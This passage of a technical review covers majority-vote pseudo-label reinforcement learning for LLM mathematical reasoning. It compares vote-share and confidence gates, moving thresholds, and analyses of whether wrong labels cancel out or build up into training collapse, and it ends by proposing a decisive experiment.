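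Sampling from such a distribution directly is impractical, so the program repeatedly rewrites a hint from a random position onwards. It accepts the new version $h'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\left(\frac{\pi(h'\mid x)}{\pi(h\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right\}.$$

At $\alpha=4$, it has only a one-in-eight chance of accepting a version half as likely as the old one. At $\alpha=0.25$, it always accepts a less likely version and has a 59% chance of accepting one twice as likely as the old one.

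Averaged over five mathematics sets, accuracy rose from TTRL's 42.3% to 49.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 40.6% to 43.3% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and from 52.9% to 54.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base. About half of the first gain comes from Minerva, where the TTRL run drifted towards near-unanimous wrong answers. The ablation on AMC separates the two kinds of hint:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, % | Qwen3-4B-Base, % |
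|---|---:|---:|
| TTRL | 44.9 | 48.2 |
| Hints only when agreement is weak | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Hints only when agreement is strong | 45.1 | 53.7 |
| Both | 48.1 | 54.5 |

For the larger model, nearly all of the improvement came from restoring disagreement on questions where the rollouts had agreed. This supports the claim that such questions stop being useful for training because the signal vanishes, even though the model could still learn from them. For the smaller model, neither kind of hint helped much alone. One AMC question is worth 1.2 points, so only the jump to 53.7% is large enough to be strong evidence.

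Some of the benefit may come from sampling more. Doubling TTRL's usual rollouts in this comparison, to 64 for the vote and 32 for the update, brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 46.9% on AMC, almost two thirds of the way from TTRL's usual score to Hi-TTRL's. The same change didn't help Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Adjusting only the temperature, up when agreement was strong and down when it was weak, raised that model's AMC score slightly but lowered its Minerva score by 7 points. The hints also increased GPU time by 54% in a run on AIME 2024.

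Restoring disagreement can also reinforce wrong answers. In the strong-agreement group, the majority answer usually stayed the same after the hints, while the rollouts became less accurate on average. If the majority is right, training can push down these extra mistakes. If all 16 initial rollouts agree on a wrong answer, that vote alone would produce no update, but hints that lower the answer's final share to 75% bring the strength of the push back up to 0.43, in favour of the wrong answer. The method therefore depends on strong majorities being mostly right, as they were in the AMC run that motivated it.

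Hi-TTRL keeps every question, so its results don't show how a gate with both a lower and an upper limit would perform. *Conf-Profile* (2025) describes a selection rule of this kind for inferring users' characteristics. The rule favours moderately difficult examples, judging difficulty by the model's confidence.

### Choosing the questions before training

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) selected strictly once, before training began. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 17,398 problems of DAPO-MATH with the same majority reward as TTRL. Accuracy on other questions rose for 400 to 600 steps and then fell. By step 1,200, the model answered every question with 1, the same collapse that Ye and colleagues later recorded.

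To prevent this, Shafayat and colleagues had the original model answer every question 32 times and kept the third of the questions with the largest vote shares. Three passes over this third take about 1,090 steps, roughly twice as many as training on the full set took to reach its peak. The model did not collapse, and it became nearly as accurate as a model trained with true answers on all the questions. Keeping the third that the model answered most accurately, which requires an answer key, also prevented collapse. Both selections worked for Qwen3-14B-Base too, even though they were based on the smaller model's answers.

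The weak signal from easy questions may explain the stability. On the easiest third of questions, chosen by true accuracy, the average pseudo-reward quickly settled around 0.9. Shafayat and colleagues used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout with the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. The push is therefore proportional to $f(1-f)$, which shrinks faster near unanimity than GRPO's $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. At an average reward of 0.9, the average push is at most 36% of its maximum. They suggest that the model had too little signal left to learn the shortcut of giving every question the same answer, and they expect that it could still collapse with longer training. If they are right, the weak signal that is the main drawback of strict selection also helps protect the model from collapse.

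The smaller number of questions could also have mattered. Shafayat and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. They attribute this to the small size of the set, because the votes settle quickly and the updates stop. They don't report a run on a random third of DAPO-MATH, which would show how much of the benefit came from choosing questions with high agreement.

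### How a fixed threshold loosens by itself

A gate that takes a new vote at every step becomes less strict as the rollouts agree more. This happened with the simple gates that Pan and colleagues added to TTRL. Suppose that training adds 1 to the log-odds of the leading answer on every question. A vote-share threshold of 0.5 then admits questions that started at 0.27 or higher. If training adds 2, it admits those that started at 0.12 or higher. To admit only the questions that started at 0.5 or higher, the threshold would have to rise to 0.73 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. FreeMatch raises its threshold for image classifiers for the same reason. Real training doesn't affect all questions equally. The model isn't trained directly on a rejected question, but training on the other questions can still make its answers to that question more uniform.

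Prasad and colleagues found that the average vote share rose with each round on every task. They offer three likely reasons: the model becomes more accurate, preference training makes its answers less varied, and training on the majority answer teaches the model to give that answer in a single rollout. Only the improvement in accuracy is a good reason to let more labels through. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares vote shares during training on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-7B. They rose faster and settled higher under TTRL than under a method that penalises uniform answers, and that method's curve was closer to the one for training on true answers. At least some of the extra agreement under TTRL therefore seems to come from the majority reward rather than better mathematics.

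### Thresholds that move

Prasad and colleagues raised ScPO's threshold by hand in the second round because the model had become more consistent. They required a vote share of 0.7 on GSM8K (6 of 8 votes) and 0.6 on MATH (5 of 8). The number of usable original questions on GSM8K fell from 5,300 to 1,400, though 5,100 model-written questions made up for the loss. On MATH, the number doubled from 600 to 1,200 despite the higher threshold.

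The stricter rule may not be the only reason for the fall on GSM8K. As the model improves, its answers to more questions become unanimous, leaving none to reject. When Prasad and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1 8B, the number fell only from 6,700 to 5,500. Accuracy improved in the second round in all these cases, but they don't report a second round with the threshold left at one half, so the value of raising it is unknown.

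The right starting threshold also depends on the task. In logic puzzles whose solution is a whole table, two rollouts rarely match exactly, so the first round required only 2 matching solutions out of 16, and the second required 8. Accuracy rose from 11.6% to 17.0% and then to 18.1%.

*VI-CuRL* (Cai and Sugiyama, 2026) ranks the questions in each batch by token-level confidence, measured as low average entropy, and keeps a set fraction from the top. Because the threshold is relative to the batch, a general rise in confidence doesn't loosen the gate. A schedule raises the fraction linearly from about 20% at the start of training to 100%, so there is no gate by the end. ScPO, by contrast, requires more agreement as training goes on.

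The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, over five random seeds. Both methods use the majority vote as the reward.

| Model | Untrained, % | TTRL, % | VI-CuRL, % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 0.1 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.8 | 43.4 |

The schedule improved results greatly where TTRL left the model worse than before training, and by less than 2 points elsewhere. This is the best evidence that a gate early in training can prevent a later collapse, even if the program removes it afterwards.

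Cai and Sugiyama attribute the stability to less noisy updates, but their own formula casts doubt on this. In runs with true rewards, the variance among the most confident 20% of questions was 20% to 45% lower than in the full batch. The formula divides that variance by the fraction of questions kept, because an average over fewer questions is less precise. Dividing by 0.2 gives the early updates about three to four times the variance of full-batch updates. The stability seems more likely to come from keeping unreliable labels out while the model is most easily misled.

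Ranking works less well with votes than with token-level confidence. With 32 rollouts, a vote share can take only 32 values, and late in training many questions may be tied at 100%. A rule that keeps the top fifth would then fill the batch with unanimous questions, from which the model learns nothing.

Thresholds that follow average confidence can also stop filtering out wrong labels. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) describes this failure in a method for labelling the parts of an image. The formula capped the threshold, so when the model supplying the labels was very confident, every label passed, including the wrong ones. The remedy was a minimum threshold that rises with the model's confidence.

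A program can also hold questions back instead of discarding them. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) trains the model first on questions with consistent answers and has it try to resolve less certain ones by reflecting on its earlier attempts. It defers questions whose entropy is still above a threshold (0.3 by default) to a later round. A strict threshold then wastes fewer questions, provided the model improves enough in the meantime to answer them.

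Another way to stop a gate from loosening is to base it on a model that does not change. RESTRAIN's question weights worked better frozen than updated, and *Conf-Profile* likewise weights rewards by a frozen confidence score, so that the model can't increase its reward just by becoming more confident. Shafayat and colleagues froze the labels, taking them all from the original model's votes. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was similar to training with updated labels. However, frozen labels don't improve as the model learns.

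None of these results compares a fixed threshold with a moving one while everything else stays the same. ScPO changed its questions and its threshold together, and the main results for VI-CuRL compare using a schedule to using no gate. Image researchers have made the direct comparison, and moving thresholds usually did better when true labels were scarce. A fair test for language models would also have to let the same number of questions pass under both thresholds, since a looser gate gives the model more to train on whether or not its threshold moves.

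## Whether wrong labels cancel out or build up

A gate discards some usable questions in order to remove wrong labels, which is worthwhile only if those labels would have done harm. Wilson and colleagues argue that most of them would not. Training sums the updates from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to one set of parameters, so wrong labels do lasting damage only if their errors shift those parameters in the same direction. Other researchers have seen training on majority labels collapse, and in one experiment removing the wrong labels prevented the collapse.

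### How little a question affects itself

Wilson and colleagues measured how much a question's own update changes the model's output on that question. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along the question's own gradient changed the model's output probabilities on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as an equal step along another question's gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, the question's own update contributed less than 1% of the total change on all three models they tested.

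These percentages somewhat understate the influence of a question's own update. The measured change falls about a hundredfold when the step shrinks tenfold, so it grows with the square of how far the output moves. Taking the square root shows that a question's own update moves its output about 3% to 9% as far as the whole batch does, which is still small enough for the other questions to determine the direction. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but at least one right rollout. By a first-order estimate, the majority-vote update made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

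In a much smaller experiment, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of six problems for which the rewarded solution was mostly wrong. Each time, the model learned to solve two other problems that it had been getting wrong. This only illustrates that learning can transfer between questions, because the reward was the model's confidence in its whole solution rather than a majority vote, and such training was already known to improve the model's answers to both test problems.

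### A shorter step and a misdirected one

Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the update that true answers would give for a batch, and $G_{\text{mv}}$ the update from majority labels on the same rollouts. Wilson and colleagues split the second into a part along the first and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{mv}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}}+E_\perp,\qquad R=\frac{\lVert E_\perp\rVert}{\lVert G_{\text{true}}\rVert}.$$

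The shrinkage $\beta$ is the fraction of the true-label step that is lost, and $R$ is the size of the misdirection. If both are 0.2, the update keeps 80% of the true-label step but points 14° away from it. Shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, and the optimisers common in this kind of training undo most of it by rescaling updates, but misdirection changes what the model learns.

Unrelated errors add up slowly. A hundred steps in random directions lead only about ten steps away from the start, while a hundred steps in one direction lead a hundred steps away. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions in a batch have wrong labels. Let $s_e$ and $s_g$ be the typical sizes of an error and of a single question's true-label update, and let $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ be the average cosines between pairs of errors and between pairs of true-label updates. Then

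$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

If the errors are unrelated, $\rho_e$ is 0 and $R$ shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If they share a direction, $R$ levels off at $\varepsilon(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, and no batch is large enough to remove it. The table works this out for half of the labels being wrong, with $\rho_g=0.02$, $s_e=s_g$ and no shrinkage:

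| Questions in the batch | Angle if errors are unrelated | Angle if errors are as alike as true-label updates |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 | 29° | 32° |
| 256 | 16° | 28° |
| 1,024 | 9° | 27° |

Random mistakes in individual rewards are even less harmful. If each true reward is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{true}}$. With a 30% chance of flipping, the expected update points the same way but is 40% as long.

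### Measuring the direction

To test this, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every rollout from five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They could then calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same rollouts. Much of each update is specific to its question, so even two true-label updates from separate halves of the questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84. They corrected for this noise with

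$$c=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}},$$

where $X$ compares a majority-vote update from one half with a true-label update from the other, $Y$ compares two true-label updates, and $Z$ compares two majority-vote updates. A value of 1 means that the two kinds of label give the same direction on average. The estimates for the five models were between 0.997 and 1.013.

The 95% interval for the cosine starts at 0.988 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which allows an angle of up to about 9°, and at 0.921 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which allows up to about 23°. The corrected cosine describes an ideally large batch. For the 164 usable questions in one real batch, the uncorrected cosine was about 0.93, an angle of 22°.

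The strongest support comes from rewards with similar error rates but different kinds of error, all calculated for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Reward | Rollouts with a wrong reward, % | Corrected cosine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 0.997 |
| True answers, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4 | 1.011 |
| True answers, about 30% flipped at random | 30.8 | 1.036 |
| True answers, about 20% flipped by length | 20.4 | 0.287 |
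| True answers, about 30% flipped by length | 31.4 | −0.129 |
| Answer with the highest total confidence | 23.3 | 0.975 |
| Answer of a randomly chosen rollout | 18.9 | 0.961 |

(Estimates can exceed 1 by chance.) The length rule removed the reward from the longest correct solutions and gave it to the shortest wrong ones. With a fifth of the rewards flipped this way, the update lost most of its agreement with the true update, and with nearly a third flipped, it pointed slightly away from the true update.

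Nobody would use such a rule on purpose, so its importance depends on how much natural voting errors resemble it. On Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the resemblance was slight. The average cosine between two questions' true-label updates was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. Between errors, the average cosine was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a reward drawn at random.

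Wilson and colleagues excluded questions with no correct rollout from their main figures because these questions have no true-label update to compare with. Majority voting still trains on them unless the rollouts are unanimous, and every positive reward it gives them is wrong. When Wilson and colleagues add these questions back for Qwen3-4B-Base in an appendix, the corrected cosine hardly changes (0.985), but $R$ rises from 0.43 to 0.75. The added questions make each batch noisier without adding a detectable common direction.

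### Twenty steps of training

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with true answers and once with majority labels, on the same questions in the same order. Each step used 256 questions from the DeepScaleR collection, with 16 rollouts each. The runs lasted 26 steps, and the main comparison is at step 20. By then the majority answer was right on only about 35% of the training questions, yet on the usable questions the two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.972.

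True answers still produced the better model. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-rollout vote rose from 0.747 to 0.845 with true answers and to 0.772 with majority labels. Single-answer accuracy rose by 26.2 points with true answers and 23.7 points with majority labels. Majority labels therefore produced about 90% of the single-answer gain but only a quarter of the vote gain, so the model mainly learned to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. It also learned something new. Of the 66 hardest problems with a wrong majority at the start, 13 ended with a right one, about three times the rate that resampling alone would produce.

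If misdirection within each step explained the gap, larger batches should narrow it. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly narrow it, but the comparison is too noisy to be conclusive. The errors might instead add up from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for true-label updates. The total error grew roughly as the number of steps to the power of 0.594. Unrelated errors of the same sizes would have given an exponent of 0.540, and the difference is unlikely to be chance ($p=0.005$).

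The formula for adding vectors gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter. With an average cosine of 0.03, the common part of the error becomes larger than the random part after about 33 steps, slightly longer than these runs lasted. But if both cosines stayed constant, the accumulated error would eventually settle below a fifth of the accumulated true signal, which suggests that slow accumulation alone would not ruin a model. A collapse probably requires the errors to become more alike during training, as they do when a model starts giving the same answer to every question. Wilson and colleagues report that the answers in the majority-label run became sharply more random after step 15, but they did not analyse that stage.

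### Removing the wrong labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested the effect of wrong labels over a much longer period. They trained three Qwen3 base models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for two passes over DAPO-MATH, or about 540 steps of 64 questions each. One run used true answers and another used majority labels. A third also used majority labels but gave a question zero weight if its label didn't match the answer key.

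With ordinary majority labels, accuracy rose and then fell sharply. The labels had been getting worse before the fall. Accuracy stayed stable when the wrong labels were masked. The same happened with Phi-4-mini-instruct and on logic puzzles.

Masking works as a perfect gate, with a label precision of 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong labels drive the collapse in runs of this length, and that a sufficiently accurate gate would prevent it. It can't show when wrong labels cause the damage, because the program masked them throughout. Masking also left fewer questions in each update, and no comparison run masked an equal number at random. Wrong labels are not the only cause of instability, since training Phi-4-mini-instruct on true answers also tended to collapse.

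In other runs, Wang, Lu and colleagues used true answers for a random fifth of the questions and majority labels for the rest. Qwen3-4B-Base then averaged 32.2% accuracy on six tests, compared with 32.0% for majority labels alone and 41.1% for true answers throughout. Wilson and colleagues' formula also predicts a small benefit. Removing a fifth of the wrong labels lowers the misdirection by 11% if the errors are unrelated and by at most 20% if they are fully shared.

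Choosing this fifth of the questions more carefully raised the average to 35.0%. The program picked the questions on which the true answer would change the advantages most, measured by the distance between the two sets of advantages. With 8 rollouts, this distance is largest, at 5.7, when every rollout gives either the wrong majority answer or the right one, because the false label then reverses every advantage. If no rollout is right, the distance is 2.8, or 0 if the wrong answer is unanimous. So the most valuable corrections were on questions that some rollouts had answered correctly.

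Over hundreds of steps, models trained only on the fifth of questions with true answers did better than models that also trained on the rest with majority labels. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that wrong labels are mostly harmless.

### Long runs and small sets

He et al. looked for settings that would let label-free training continue indefinitely and found none. They tested five rewards computed from the model's own outputs, including the majority vote, and varied the sampling temperature, the size of updates, the number of rollouts and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every run improved and then declined. The most stable combination for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-MATH lasted about 1,000 steps.

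Majority-vote training collapsed sooner with more rollouts per question. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for a full pass over the data, about 270 steps, with 8 or fewer. Extra rollouts remove sampling errors, which are largely unrelated between questions and should cancel out anyway. Training then reinforces the model's most common answers more consistently, whether or not they are correct.

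The time of collapse also depended on the model. He and colleagues propose using it to predict how much a model would gain from training on true answers. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse generally gained more, and measuring the time of collapse used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. They describe the method as needing no answer key, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, which can't be checked without an answer key.

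Wilson and colleagues suggest that errors may accumulate when training repeats the same questions many times. If so, their short run on fresh questions would be safe, while long training on a small set would be dangerous. The results from He and colleagues contradict this. In the table, the first row is Wilson and colleagues' run, the sixth is the unmasked run from the masking experiment, and the rest are from He and colleagues.

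| Training questions | Passes over them | Steps | Outcome |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| About 6,700 | 1 | 26 | Improved |
| 32 | 600 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | 600 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | 600 | Collapsed |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | 600 | Collapsed |
| 17,398 | 2 | 540 | Collapsed |
| About 40,000 | 1 | About 625 | Vote share rose while accuracy fell |

The last run used DeepScaleR, as Wilson and colleagues did, and trained on each question only once. Fresh questions therefore don't prevent a decline if training goes on long enough, and the smallest sets, whose questions were repeated most often, were the safest. The two sides mostly describe different lengths of training. Wilson and colleagues measured single updates and a run of 26 steps, while the collapses appeared over hundreds of steps.

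Small sets probably avoid the problem because, as Shafayat and colleagues suggested, the votes settle and the updates stop. According to He and colleagues, training on a few questions also changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. The difference is modest, and they measured it on the training questions, so it is weak evidence about changes elsewhere.

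He and colleagues also chose 32 questions on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right, but the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. By contrast, accuracy fell to zero when Wang and colleagues trained on the 30 AIME 2025 questions with mostly wrong labels, as described earlier. The results may be compatible, since Wang and colleagues tested on the training questions and He and colleagues tested on others. Training on a small set may preserve a model's general ability while reinforcing wrong answers to the questions in that set.

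### Wrong answers in the answer key

Majority labels change with the model, so training on a wrong one can make the model more likely to produce it again. A fixed answer key has no such loop, which makes the other effects of wrong labels easier to see. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that no rollout matches, which waste data, from wrong labels that some rollouts match, which training reinforces. A wrong majority label is always the second kind, because it comes from the rollouts. Early in training, accuracy rose about equally on questions with right and wrong labels, and the questions with wrong labels fell behind only later. This is consistent with the rest of the batch outweighing a wrong label at first but not indefinitely.

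*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether wrong rewards only slow learning down or also change where it ends. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) provides evidence that they change where it ends. Zhu and Kang replaced true answers with wrong ones that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced itself. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right in an earlier data set of this kind, which had made wrong labels look nearly harmless, and they removed those right answers. They trained for three passes, after which the model no longer improved. Accuracy was 1.5% lower than with correct labels when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all of them were.

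Much of this loss may come from the lack of right labels rather than the presence of wrong ones. The model trained on entirely wrong answers scored close to one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, though somewhat lower on some tests. Wrong labels also seem to do harm themselves. Given several attempts, the model trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than it had before training, and responses became 5% to 24% shorter as the share of wrong labels grew. Errors linked to length did the most damage in Wilson and colleagues' measurements, so natural errors may also push responses in this direction, but nobody has measured this.

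How much noise a model tolerates depends on its earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced true answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models learned mathematics almost normally with 30% of the labels wrong and tolerated up to 70%. Llama models did worse on mathematics once half of the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training in the subject. Wilson and colleagues found no such difference between the model families in the direction of single updates, which is another reason not to extend their result to whole training runs.

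### What this means for gates

Wilson and colleagues did not test a gate, so the conclusions about gates here are inferences. In the earlier invented set of 100 questions, a vote-share gate of 0.8 passes 48 labels and lowers the fraction of wrong ones from 24% to 20%. The next table applies the misdirection formula to those numbers, for batches of 256 questions and under the same assumptions as before. In its second row, the errors on the ten questions where the model is confidently wrong are as similar to each other as true-label updates are, and all other errors are unrelated.

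| Errors | No gate | Gate | Gate, with the batch refilled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All unrelated | 11° | 14° | 10° |
| Confident ones shared | 12° | 16° | 14° |

If all errors are unrelated, the gate makes the direction slightly worse, because a smaller batch averages out less noise. Replacing the rejected questions with others that pass the gate restores the batch size and gives a small improvement. If the confident errors are shared, the gate does harm even with a full batch, because it removes the errors that would have cancelled and gives the shared ones more weight. The gate would help if errors from weak majorities shared a direction and confident errors didn't, which could happen if a model falls back on the same guess whenever it is unsure.

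A gate that selects single rollouts by token-level confidence could also introduce a bias like the one Wilson and colleagues measured in rewards that favoured confident answers. Those rewards pointed slightly away from the true direction. For one of them, the corrected cosine after controlling for length was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. These results apply less directly to a gate that selects whole questions.

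A related drawback of labels from a frozen model is that they can weaken updates. At step 20 of Wilson and colleagues' run, the starting model's votes were right almost as often as current votes (33% of questions against 35%). But they produced only 63% of the true-label step, compared with 98% for current votes, and turned the step by about 25° instead of 14°. The stability that Shafayat and colleagues saw with frozen labels may partly come from weaker updates.

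VI-CuRL's early confidence gate prevented later collapses, which fits poorly with the view that early errors are harmless. Either some early errors were already shared, or the gate helped for a reason mostly unrelated to label errors, such as starting with easier questions.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would train one model on majority labels for at least 1,000 steps, with fresh questions and an answer key that only the researchers' measurements and masks can use. Every run would train on the same number of questions per update, so that a gate could not win or lose merely by changing the size of the batch. The runs would differ only in which questions they leave out:

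- none
- those that fail a vote-share gate
- the same number chosen at random
- all with wrong labels
- those with wrong labels, but only during the first 100 steps
- those with wrong labels, but only after the first 100 steps

Two more runs would test whether collapse depends on the kind of wrong labels or on their number. At each step, the first run would remove the half of the wrong labels whose errors are closest in direction to past errors, and the second would remove the other half, so both would train on the same number of wrong labels. If only the first run avoided collapse, shared errors would be the cause. If both did equally well or badly, the number of wrong labels would matter more than Wilson and colleagues suppose.

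Every 25 steps, the researchers would also measure $\rho_e$ separately for questions that pass and fail the gate. A gate is worth using if the errors it rejects are more alike than the errors it accepts, and if the gated run performs better at the end than the run with random removals. The test would need several random seeds and at least one Llama model alongside Qwen, because the two families have behaved very differently when trained on wrong labels.
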